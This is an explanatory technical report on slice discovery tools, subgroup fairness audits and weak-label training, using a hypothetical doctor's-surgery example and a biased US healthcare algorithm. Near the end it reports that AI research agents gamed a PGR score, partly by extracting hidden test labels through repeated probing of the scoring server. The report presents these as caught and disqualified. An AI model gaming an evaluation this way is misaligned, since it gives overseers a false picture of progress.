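| Method | Correlation slices | Rare slices | Noisy-label slices |
|---|---|---|---|
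| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD also found recognisable slices in data without planted ones. A hair-colour classifier correctly classified 76.4% of people with blond hair, but only 33.8% of those in the slice MCSD returned. The images sampled from that slice showed men. In street scenes, MCSD returned night-time images for both pedestrians and traffic lights.

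*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes the images before grouping them rather than after. A GPT model proposes attributes of the main object, the background and the whole image, then tags every image. The software lists combinations of tags, such as "white, not holding anything", and ranks them by the classifier's accuracy on the matching images. Adding a tag can never increase the number of matches, so the software can drop any combination that matches fewer than ten images, along with every longer combination that contains it. The search was about 510 times as fast as checking every combination of four attributes.

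Slice discovery tools can report slices that look weak only by chance. On photographs of five kinds of bear, HiBug2 reported 1,086 error slices for one classifier, each at least 20 percentage points less accurate than the classifier's average. If a classifier had a 78% chance of getting any image right, it would have about a 5% chance of getting five or fewer right on a slice of ten, so nearly 50 of every 1,000 such slices would count as error slices by chance.

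Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE starts with the examples that the model got wrong:

1. Find the concepts that would change the class prediction most if someone altered them.
2. Cluster the mistakes by the model's predictions for those concepts, favouring groups that share the same true and predicted concepts.
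3. Describe each cluster by the concepts that do most to determine which examples belong to it.

Konforti and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets, each with two known error slices. Each cell below gives precision-at-10, then the share of the whole discovered slice that belongs to the true slice. These figures are for models that learned the concepts before the classes.

| Dataset | GEORGE | Domino | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
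|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.22 / 0.13 | 0.72 / 0.17 | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.78 / 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.49 / 0.17 | 0.63 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.51 | 0.92 / 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.83 / 0.69 | 0.70 / 0.51 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.76 |
| MNIST-Sum (pairs of digits) | 0.17 / 0.09 | 0.44 / 0.20 | 0.50 / 0.56 | 0.95 / 0.90 |

A discovered slice can have high precision-at-10 even when most of its images don't belong to the true slice. In Domino's result on Waterbirds, about seven of the top ten images belonged to the true slice, but only 17% of the whole discovered slice did.

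CB-SLICE searches only among mistakes, where the known error slices are more concentrated, and Konforti and colleagues think this advantage probably explains its lead. CB-SLICE needs a model that predicts concepts and accurate concept labels to train that model, which few developers have.

All these scores measure how well a tool finds slices that someone already knew about. *GH-ESD* (2025) points out that the benchmarks mainly cover whole-image classification and simple spurious correlations, such as the one between bird type and background in Waterbirds. A good score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a tool will find an unknown problem in medical messages or chatbot conversations.

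### Slices that mislead the people who read them

Users have to turn a group of examples into a claim about the model, such as "it misses stop signs in snow". In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether such claims are true. They ran Domino and PlaneSpot on a model that detects objects in everyday photographs, and used random samples of its mistakes as a baseline. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices of 20 images and wrote down where they thought the model underperformed.

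The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each description. They counted a claim as correct if the model was at least 20 points less accurate on these than on photographs of the same object in general. They found enough photographs to test 136 of the 180 claims.

| Source of the slice | Correct claims | Images that fitted the student's description (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
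| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino was significantly better than random mistakes. Domino and PlaneSpot produced equally coherent slices by this measure, and coherence did not predict whether a claim was correct. Of the claims where at least 15 of the 20 images fitted the description, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all claims based on the two tools.

The students also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each slice. They all gave the same description for only 25% of the tools' slices, and they gave three different descriptions for 30%.

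A coherent slice can mislead because slice discovery tools select for errors. Suppose a model detects 90% of stop signs, both overall and in 1,000 photographs taken in snow, so it misses 100 of the signs in snow. If a tool returns 20 snowy photographs and 15 of them are misses, the model's accuracy on the discovered slice is 25%, even though snow doesn't affect its accuracy. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) cites Johnson's study as showing that models that underperform on a discovered slice often don't underperform on the complete slice for the same concept.

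The remedy is to complete the slice before measuring accuracy. Yang and colleagues built SemSlicer to do this. A user names a property, such as "Muslim", and a language model decides whether each text in the dataset is related to it. They tested it on 26 slices from four datasets. Seven had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole, and the automatic version found all seven, with one false alarm, even though its slices had an average F1 score of only 71.6 out of 100. Sorting 6,000 comments cost about $1.70 per slice, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

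Some discovered slices have no clear description. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, removed the labels from Domino's mixture model so that it could group unlabelled medical images. They added two kinds of mark to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, each more common on images of patients with an enlarged heart. An analysis using only information about the lines missed the larger accuracy gap caused by the tags. Domino's groups revealed this gap without information about either mark.

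On unaltered chest X-rays, the method consistently found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups were near 90%. But these groups did not match the patients' recorded sex, age or ethnicity, so a doctor would not know which patients to worry about.

Domino found a group of 738 skin lesion images on which the model was only 5% accurate. Only 17 of the lesions were malignant, so at least 680 of the model's roughly 700 mistakes were false alarms. Because Domino groups images partly by the model's prediction, this group may be mainly a collection of false alarms rather than a type of lesion that the model handles badly.

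### Two slices in the wrong order

So far, a trusted label has determined whether each prediction was a mistake. If a developer has only weak labels, the tools can measure only how often the student disagrees with its teacher.

Suppose the receptionist at the doctor's surgery gets 30% of the labels wrong on each of two slices. The first slice is calmly worded emergencies, which the receptionist marks as routine whenever they contain no alarming word. The student learns this pattern and copies every mistake. The second slice is messages from Friday afternoons, where the mistakes are random and the student corrects them all. The student also matches every label that was right.

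| Slice | Weak labels that are wrong | Student's measured error | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calmly worded emergencies | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Friday-afternoon messages | 30% | 30% | 0% |

A tool that ranks slices by measured error puts the Friday messages first and the emergencies last, the reverse of their true order.

The same thing can happen in less extreme cases. For yes-or-no labels, let e be the share of weak labels that are wrong on a slice, c the share of those that the student corrects, and b the share of correct labels on which the student is wrong. Then:

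measured error = ec + (1 − e)b

true error = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)b

Suppose that on both slices 30% of the weak labels are wrong (e) and the student gets 5% of the correctly labeled messages wrong (b). Suppose also that the student corrects 20% of the wrong labels on the emergencies and 80% on the Friday messages. Its measured error is then 9.5% on the emergencies, where its true error is 27.5%, and 27.5% on the Friday messages, where its true error is 9.5%. The measured errors still rank the two slices in the wrong order.

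Subtracting the first formula from the second gives:

true error − measured error = e(1 − 2c)

A student's accuracy on a slice, measured against weak labels, equals its true accuracy only if the labels are all correct or the student corrects exactly half of their mistakes. If it corrects fewer, the slice looks better than it is, and if it corrects more, the slice looks worse. So a student that is good at correcting its teacher's mistakes will appear to fail on the slices where it has improved most on the teacher.

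Weak labels don't always change which of two slices has the higher error. On each slice, measured error can differ from true error by at most the share of labels that are wrong, so if the gap in measured error is large enough, the ranking is correct. If 5% of the labels are wrong on each slice and the measured errors are 40% and 10%, the true errors are at least 35% and at most 15%, respectively. But this requires knowing the share of wrong labels on each slice, and the overall share isn't enough because a small slice barely affects it.

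The teacher's labels also can't show whether the student is less accurate than the teacher on a slice. The teacher scores 100% against its own labels, so the student appears worse on every slice where the two disagree, including those where it has corrected the teacher's mistakes.

### Which steps still work

Weak labels affect some parts of each method much more than others:

| Method | Steps that don't need trusted labels | Steps that do |
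|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | Extracting and compressing features | Separating the classes before clustering; finding the worst cluster to train on |
| Domino | Embedding the examples; grouping them by content and prediction; matching phrases to groups | Grouping by type of error; ranking by error |
| MCSD | Measuring compactness | Measuring loss |
| HiBug2 | Proposing attributes; tagging images; listing combinations | Ranking combinations by accuracy |
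| CB-SLICE | Predicting concepts; measuring their effect on a prediction | Selecting the mistakes; comparing predicted concepts with true ones |
| SemSlicer | Finding all texts that match a description | Testing whether the model underperforms on them |

Domino uses labels to calculate the class averages for its descriptions, but a few wrong labels would barely change an average.

CB-SLICE is especially vulnerable to weak labels because it discards every example the model appears to have got right. With the receptionist's labels, it would discard all the calmly worded emergencies before the search began.

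GEORGE could make the student worse, because its last step would concentrate training on clusters where the predictions differ from the weak labels, such as the Friday messages, and push the new model to reproduce the receptionist's mistakes. The argument that clustering reveals underperforming subclasses also fails, because it assumes that the subclasses share a true label. If the student treats a calmly worded emergency exactly like a routine message, the two can have identical features even though only one prediction is right. Embeddings from a separate model may still distinguish them.

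Domino's benchmark may include cases where the labels are wrong and the model is right. Eyuboglu and colleagues say the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, which suggests that the noisy-label slices have wrong labels in all three. A model that learned the correct rule would then disagree with up to 30% of the labels on such a slice. Finding the slice would help a developer repair the labels, but would not show that the model fails there.

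Yu and colleagues' results contain similar cases. Among people labelled as not blond, Domino's slice and a simple list of the highest losses both included women with brown or blond hair. The researchers attribute the blond women's inclusion to wrong labels. In a dataset of online comments, a classifier detected 61.2% of those labelled toxic but only 25.2% of those in the slice MCSD returned. Most comments in the slice were positive about minority groups, and the researchers say only that some of them are actually toxic. The classifier may have been right about the others if their labels were wrong.

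In *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023) ran slice discovery without any trusted labels. They studied data labelled by several imperfect rules, whose outputs software combines into one label per example. A rule can work well for one group and poorly for another, as when a credit-score threshold misjudges recent immigrants because they have had less time to build a credit history. In their mathematical model, a rule's accuracy on a group falls towards 50% the further the group is from the cases the rule suits best, even if the true labels are fair.

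The method moves examples from the group where a rule is less accurate towards similar examples in the other group, and takes the rule's labels from there. On a bank marketing dataset, one version raised accuracy from 67.4% to 87.6%, compared with 91.2% for a model trained on true labels. On census data, another version lowered accuracy from 71.7% to 56.0%.

Shin and colleagues used slice discovery to look for unknown groups, with the combined weak labels in place of true ones. This extension of their method achieved the best published results on five of ten standard datasets. Slices found with weak labels can therefore be useful for training. But these results are averages, so they don't show that the model made the most mistakes on those slices.

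Human review can improve the search for slices, but confirming that an example belongs to a slice doesn't correct its task label. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), a person confirms whether selected examples belong to a slice, and the algorithm uses the answers to refine the search. The method still assumes that every example has a task label. At the surgery, a reviewer could confirm that a message is a calmly worded emergency while the software continued to count "routine" as the right answer.

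The reviewer should therefore spend some time checking the labels. A doctor who reviewed only the messages where the student and the receptionist disagreed would see only Friday messages that the student had labelled correctly. The missed emergencies are among the messages where the two agree, so the doctor would have to read some of those too, perhaps starting with groups whose descriptions suggest a serious risk.

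## Subgroup audits, and a hospital algorithm audited with a better label

A subgroup audit measures a model's errors on each group in a predefined family, such as every combination of age, sex and race, whereas slice discovery tools search for groups that nobody has defined. Both depend on which labels are treated as correct. An audit of a widely used US healthcare algorithm shows how much the choice of label matters, because the researchers could check the same scores against two different labels.

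### Cost as a stand-in for illness

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained one tool's scores at a large academic hospital, along with its input data and the patients' health records.

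Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile, and it asked doctors to consider enrolling any of their patients above the 55th percentile.

The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. If the score reflected need equally well for both groups, they should have been about equally ill in the year it was meant to predict. But at the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Blood pressure and diabetes severity are useful checks because a count of diagnosed conditions can miss illness in people who see doctors less often.

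The problem was the algorithm's training label, each patient's total medical costs. The algorithm did not use race. Sicker patients usually have higher costs, so cost is a reasonable weak label for need. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' costs were $1,801 lower per year on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to reaching care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' own biases. The label therefore understated the needs of many sick Black patients, and the model learned to understate them too.

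An audit that used cost as the correct answer would have found almost nothing wrong:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

At similar scores, the two groups' costs differ by only 3 to 4%. More accurate cost predictions would not have helped, because even perfect ones would rank a sick patient who receives little care below an equally sick patient who receives more.

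### The effect of changing the label

The researchers then trained three new models in the same way, each with a different label. The labels were total costs, avoidable costs from emergency visits and hospital stays, and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest. The middle columns show the share of the test set's costs and illness that those patients accounted for.

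| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform fairly similarly by the usual measures, and a developer could defend any of them. But the share of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles from the first model, trained on cost, to the last, trained on something closer to need. This comparison shows the harm from a weak label, but it isn't a case of a rising average hiding a loss, because the model trained on cost was also worse at finding illness among patients as a whole.

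Human review corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with the same scores would have given 18.3%, and picking the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

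### Groups that overlap

Race was an obvious attribute to check, but patients also differ by age, sex, insurance and many other attributes, and a model can fail on a combination of them. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with two attributes. A population has equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. A classifier accepts every Black man and every White woman and rejects everyone else:

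| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by sex find no difference. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, compare this with the US case *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, in which five Black women sued the company. The court refused to let them sue on behalf of Black women as a group. The judge worried about how many protected groups this would create.

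The number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of attributes. Defining groups by 18 yes-or-no attributes, each set to yes, no or ignored, gives 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, possible groups. These groups overlap, so a change that helps one can harm another.

An auditor can't demand good results for every possible set of people, because the people a model got wrong are also a set. Kearns and colleagues therefore consider only groups that a fairly simple rule can define. This keeps the data requirements manageable, because the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes rather than the number of groups.

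### What the size weight does to a rare slice

In Kearns and colleagues' definition, a classifier passes an audit if every group in the family satisfies:

group's share of the population × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ γ

The auditor chooses the limit γ. The rate can be the acceptance rate, as in the example above, where the product for Black women is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. It can also be the false positive rate, and then the share includes only group members whose correct answer is "no". The same approach works for false negatives.

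Comparing acceptance rates between groups doesn't require labels, so weak labels can't distort the result. But it doesn't measure errors. A doctor's surgery should probably mark a larger share of messages as urgent for patients in their eighties than for patients in their twenties, so a difference between those rates doesn't by itself show that any messages were marked wrongly.

The formula includes the group's share because rates in small groups are hard to estimate. This is statistically sensible, but a serious failure in a rare group then counts for very little. In the surgery example, calmly worded emergencies are 5% of messages, and the student gets 50% of them wrong, compared with 17.7% of all messages. Applied to these error rates, the formula gives 0.05 × 0.323, or about 0.016, so the student passes if γ is 0.02. A group containing half of all messages would reach that limit with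 a gap of only 4 points.

Signs of suicidal thoughts appear in 0.05% of ChatGPT messages. To catch even a complete failure on these messages, an auditor would have to set γ below 0.0005, and a random sample of 20,000 messages would contain only about ten of them.

One remedy is to audit only the cases where a mistake is dangerous. Suppose that half of all emergencies are calmly worded, and the student misses 50% of those and 10% of the others. Among emergencies alone, the overall miss rate is 30%, so the calmly worded slice has a gap of 20 points and a share of one half. The product is now 0.10, five times the limit. But a doctor must first identify a sample of real emergencies, including those the receptionist marked as routine.

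### Why the search is hard

Checking one group is easy, but finding the worst one among hundreds of millions without checking them all is hard. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is essentially as hard as agnostic learning, the problem of finding the best rule in a given class when no rule fits the data perfectly.

The proof treats the classifier's decisions as something to predict. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all people, and accepts members of one group more often than that. The group's share of the population is s, and its acceptance rate is higher than average by d. Now guess "accepted" for every member of the group and "rejected" for everyone else. The guess is correct with probability:

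1/2 + 2sd

For Black men in the example, s is 1/4 and d is 1/2, so the guess is right 75% of the time and wrong only about White women. If the classifier accepts the group less often than average, the two guesses swap places.

If the classifier treats a group differently, membership in that group predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance. Conversely, any simple rule that predicts the decisions better than chance picks out a group with an unusual acceptance rate. An efficient method for finding such groups would therefore also find such rules, and vice versa.

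This makes auditing hard in theory, because under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no efficient method can always find the best rule, even for simple combinations of attributes. In practice, ordinary learning algorithms often find good rules, so an auditor can use them to search for groups. Kearns and colleagues did this with linear regression on crime data with 18 protected attributes. They also built the search into training, as a game in which an auditor repeatedly looks for the worst group and a learner adjusts the classifier in response.

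An auditor can confirm a bad group found by such a search by measuring the group's error rate directly, but a bad group may still exist if the search finds nothing. Hsu and colleagues point out that linear regression does not guarantee that the search will find one.

They looked for a guarantee in a simpler setting, where the attributes follow a normal distribution. Each group consists of everyone whose weighted sum of attributes is above a cut-off. If the cut-off divides the population exactly in half, their method finds a group whose gap in acceptance rates is close to the largest. The running time is manageable for a fixed level of precision but rises steeply as the auditor demands more precision.

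For other cut-offs, the researchers prove that no efficient method can guarantee a useful answer, even if it only has to report whether an unfair group exists. The proof assumes that a problem used in cryptography is hard to solve. The guarantee therefore covers only groups that contain half the population, which excludes rare groups. Yes-or-no attributes such as sex don't follow a bell curve, and the researchers leave combinations of attributes to future work. Within those limits, a pass is meaningful because an auditor can test whether the data have the properties the method needs.

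### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Many models give a probability instead of a yes or no. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe two standards for auditing them over a family of groups:

- **Multiaccuracy**, as later work calls it, requires the average prediction for each group to be within a small margin of the true rate.
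- **Multicalibration** also requires this among the members of each group who receive the same prediction. Of the people in any group who are given a 30% risk, about 30% should have the outcome.

Multiaccuracy alone is a weak standard. Suppose 100 messages come from patients over 80, and 20 of them are emergencies. A model predicts a 40% risk for 50 messages, none of which is an emergency, and a 0% risk for the other 50, which include all 20 emergencies. Its average prediction is 20%, which matches the true rate, even though it ranks the messages backwards. Multicalibration rules out this model because 40% of the messages with a predicted risk of 0% are emergencies.

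A model that gave all 100 messages a 20% risk would be calibrated for this group but useless for deciding which to read first. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a lender that assigns everyone in a poor community the same low chance of repaying, which harms the members who would repay. They include many smaller, overlapping groups in the family, so that the model must also be accurate for people in the community who can be identified from the data as good borrowers.

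A developer can reach multicalibration with a loop of audits and corrections:

1. Search the family for a group, and a predicted value within it, where the average prediction is too far from the average label.
2. Shift those predictions by the difference.
3. Repeat until the search finds no more.

The loop has to end because each correction reduces the average squared error. If a correction applies to a share s of all inputs, and the predictions for those inputs were off by d on average, the reduction is sd². A model that predicts 50% for everyone starts with an average squared error of 0.25. If every correction applies to at least 1% of inputs and fixes a gap of at least 10 percentage points, each one reduces the error by at least 0.0001, so there can be at most 2,500 corrections.

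So the developer can also fix the groups without giving up average accuracy, measured by squared error. But the search in the first step is again as hard as agnostic learning, and the groups can't be too small. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' simplest analysis, halving the minimum group size multiplies the number of labelled examples needed by 64, although they improve on this.

All these benefits assume good labels. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say their method addresses bias introduced while learning from data, not bias already in the data. A perfect predictor of medical costs would be multicalibrated for cost on every possible group but would still underrate the health needs of sick Black patients.

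Like GEORGE's last step, the loop could even do harm with the receptionist's labels, by pulling the student's correct predictions on the Friday-afternoon messages back towards the wrong labels.

### Labels that are less accurate for one group

Label errors can also make a fair model look unfair. Suppose a model detects 80% of emergencies and falsely flags 20% of routine messages, both for English speakers and for patients who write in a second language. The auditor's labels are accurate for the first group. For the second, a fifth of the "urgent" labels and a fifth of the "routine" labels are wrong, and these errors are independent of the model's.

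Among the second group's "urgent" labels, the model flags 80% of the real emergencies and 20% of the rest, so its measured detection rate is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20, or 68%. Its measured false alarm rate is 32% by the same reasoning. The audit reports a gap that doesn't exist. A developer could close it by making the model worse for English speakers:

| Detection rate / false alarm rate | English speakers | Second-language writers |
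|---|---|---|
| Measured before the correction | 80% / 20% | 68% / 32% |
| True before the correction | 80% / 20% | 80% / 20% |
| Measured after the correction | 68% / 32% | 68% / 32% |
| True after the correction | 68% / 32% | 80% / 20% |

The audit now shows perfect equality, but the correction has created a real gap of 12 points. In general, if a is the share of a group's positive labels that are wrong and b the share of its negative ones, then:

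measured detection − measured false alarms = (1 − a − b) × (true detection − true false alarms)

If a and b differ between groups, equal measured rates usually mean unequal true ones.

*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2021) reaches the same conclusion, but uses a formula that is wrong for new examples. The formula treats the model's answer as depending only on the weak label, which would be true only of training examples that the model had memorised. In one of the paper's worked examples, the formula gives a true detection rate of 42%, while counting the cases gives 67%.

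The worked example itself is sound, and it shows how much harm a false correction can do. A quarter of one group's labels are wrong, and the other group's are all correct. Equalizing the measured detection rates cuts accuracy in the correctly labelled group from 100% to 50% and leaves it at 83% in the other group, so neither group benefits.

Wang and colleagues also tested this on census data by flipping 30% of the women's income labels and leaving the men's alone. Training for equal detection rates lowered accuracy from 91.6% to 88.3% for women and from 80.4% to 73.0% for men. The men lost more even though their labels were accurate, and the accuracy gap grew from 11 points to 15. The researchers propose adjusting the training for each group's rate of label errors, but a developer has to estimate those rates first.

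### Choosing groups for the correction

Even when the labels are accurate and the gap is real, the group with the worst results may be the wrong one to use when fixing the model. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) give the example of a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex. Other researchers had tried and failed to fix this by rebalancing the training data by sex. Later work found that the model was using chest drains and ECG wires as shortcuts, and that these appeared at different rates in men and women. Balancing the test data for them eliminated the gap between the sexes.

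Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets. In the chest X-ray version, the model has to detect fluid around the lungs, and the shortcut is whether the patient has a pacemaker. In the training data, this matches the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, it matches only half the time, so the shortcut is useless.

Rebalancing by sex fails because the two sexes are already equally common, so the shortcut works on 87.5% of the training data before and after. Even training only on the sex with the weaker shortcut would leave it working on 80% of the data. Giving equal weight to the four combinations of pacemaker and diagnosis lowers that share to 50%, the same as in the test data.

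Alloula and colleagues trained 306 models, using four correction methods and up to 15 ways of dividing the data into groups. Depending on the division, results ranged from much better to substantially worse than with no correction. They suggest that a division works well if reweighting its groups can make the training data resemble the unbiased test data. They could check this because they had built the shortcut themselves. A developer who sees only a gap between men and women would still have to find out what causes it.

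## Predicting bad slices from agreement, confidence and weak-model failures

A subgroup audit needs labels accurate enough to count mistakes. A developer who has only weak labels can still measure how often the student agrees with its teacher, how confident each model is, and whether similar inputs have similar labels. If these signals revealed where the weak labels are wrong, the developer could correct them or send those cases to an expert. The AI agents that raised PGR to 0.97 on chat preferences used such signals.

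### Nine agents and a single score

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model on weak labels. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The agents ran their own experiments, shared findings and code, and could send predictions as often as they liked to a server that returned a PGR each time. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. The human researchers' best PGR was 0.23.

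The three tasks in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) each had two possible answers. The model had to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, or decide whether a maths or coding solution was correct. The agents developed their methods on the chat data, and the researchers then tested two of these methods on maths and code. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The other reached 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code. It relied on the student's guesses before training, which were much less accurate on code.

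The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems and data about which replies people find helpful. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the EM posterior, which had a PGR of only 0.78 on chat. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

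Some agents scored well without solving the problem. On maths, one found that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, and had the student choose it. On code, agents grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them, because some models were right more often. Agents also worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Anthropic says the team caught and disqualified such entries.

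The shortcuts on maths and code also worked on test problems chosen to differ from the training data, so those tests didn't expose them. But choosing the most common answer fails wherever most attempts make the same mistake. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a later set-up in which a separate evaluator keeps the held-out data away from the agents. That makes test labels harder to extract, but it doesn't show how a method performs on each slice.

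Wen and colleagues report no results by slice. But if the gap between teacher and ceiling is the same on every slice and no slice has a PGR above 1, their averages limit how large a slice could have fallen below the teacher. With an overall PGR of 0.97, such a slice must contain less than 3% of the inputs. For the EM posterior, with a PGR of 0.78, it must contain less than 22%.

### The EM posterior

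The EM posterior estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong and corrects the label accordingly. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a technique that alternates between estimating hidden values, here the true labels, and updating a model to fit those estimates. The agents' version has four steps:

1. Ask the student, before any training, which of two replies is better. Repeat this with several prompts and with the replies in both orders.
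2. Estimate the teacher's error rates on each example from the teacher's confidence, the student's average preference, how much that preference varies between prompts, and whether the two models agree.
3. Combine the teacher's label with the student's preference to get a corrected probability.
4. Train the student on the corrected labels, use its new predictions to update the error rates, and correct the labels again. Do this twice.

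The pseudocode makes it possible to reason about a small slice with consistently wrong labels, although nobody has tested this. Suppose a doctor's surgery used the method on its messages. Let π be the student's initial probability that a message is urgent. Let h be the chance that the receptionist marks an urgent message "urgent", and f the chance that the receptionist marks a routine one "urgent". If the receptionist marked the message "routine", the corrected probability that it is urgent is:

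π(1 − h) / [π(1 − h) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

If the receptionist marked it "urgent", h and f replace 1 − h and 1 − f. The table shows three messages that are all truly urgent, with made-up figures:

| Receptionist's label | π | h | f | Corrected probability of "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80% | 50% | 5% | 68% |
| Routine | 10% | 90% | 5% | 1% |
| Urgent | 5% | 70% | 10% | 27% |

The method corrects the label on the first message because the student already recognised the emergency and the receptionist seemed unreliable. The second message misled both of them, and combining their opinions makes the wrong answer look almost certain. Even if the method gave the receptionist's label no weight, it would still be left with the student's own estimate of 10%. The receptionist labelled the third message correctly, but the method overrides that label. If a slice contains many messages like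 the third, the student could end up doing worse than its teacher on that slice.

Estimating error rates from a few features also averages over slices. Suppose 1,000 messages have the same values for every feature. Fifty are calmly worded emergencies that the receptionist marked "routine", and 19 of the other 950 also have wrong labels. The true error rate is 6.9%, so even with a perfect estimate, the method would keep every label, including the 69 wrong ones. The method may also fail to find the true rate, because unlabelled data alone can't determine it.

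### Overlap density

The agents' method called overlap density discards labels instead of correcting them. It scores each label on four signals:

- whether a simple classifier, trained on other examples, can predict the label from the student's internal representation of the input
- how many of the input's nearest neighbours in that representation have the same label
- how close those neighbours are
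- whether the teacher is moderately confident, ideally about 89%.

The method keeps the half of the labels with the highest combined scores, balances the classes and trains the student on what remains. It reached a PGR of 0.75 on chat.

Again, we can only infer the method's effect on a slice with wrong labels, which depends on how the student represents the slice. If the student represents calmly worded emergencies as similar to obvious ones, their "routine" labels will conflict with the neighbours' labels, and the method will probably drop them. That would help, because the student could then learn the right answer from the neighbours.

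If the calmly worded emergencies are close to truly routine messages, their wrong labels match the labels around them, so the method will tend to keep them. The same is true if they form a separate group in which every label is "routine". If the method kept the whole group while discarding half the data, the group's share of the training data would double from 5% to 10%.

The method could make the outcome worse if only a few of the group's labels are correct, because it may remove them. Suppose the separate group contains 100 emergencies and the receptionist marked 20 of them "urgent". A wrong label will then match about 80% of its neighbours' labels and a correct one only about 20%, so the method is likely to remove the correct ones. A student trained on the remaining labels might get all 100 messages wrong, whereas the receptionist got 20 right.

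The other two signals could reduce this harm. A rare slice may have few close neighbours, which lowers its score. The confidence signal also penalises 99% confidence from the teacher about as heavily as 67% confidence, since extreme confidence may come from a shortcut. Another of the agents' methods, which reached a PGR of 0.68, instead favours high confidence by training the student first on the half of the labels where the teacher is most confident, then on all of them. With this method, the student would learn the teacher's mistakes early on a slice where the teacher is confidently wrong.

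### An earlier meaning of overlap

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, had used "overlap density" differently, to mean the share of examples that contain both an easy pattern, which the teacher and student can both use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. The teacher labels these examples correctly because of the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them.

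At the surgery, the easy pattern might be an alarming word, and the hard pattern might be a new symptom soon after a change of medicine. The receptionist marks messages that contain both as urgent because of the word. If the student learns from these messages that the hard pattern also indicates urgency, it can recognise emergencies that contain no alarming word. This is a good reason to hope that a student will do well on a slice where its teacher does badly.

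To find the overlapping examples, Shin and colleagues first set aside those where the teacher has low confidence, assuming that these contain only the hard pattern. They then look for examples that resemble them among the ones where the teacher is more confident. In their mathematical model, the teacher gives every hard-only example a probability of exactly 50%. But a receptionist who sees no alarming word may feel sure that the message is routine, and the procedure would then treat a hard example as an easy one.

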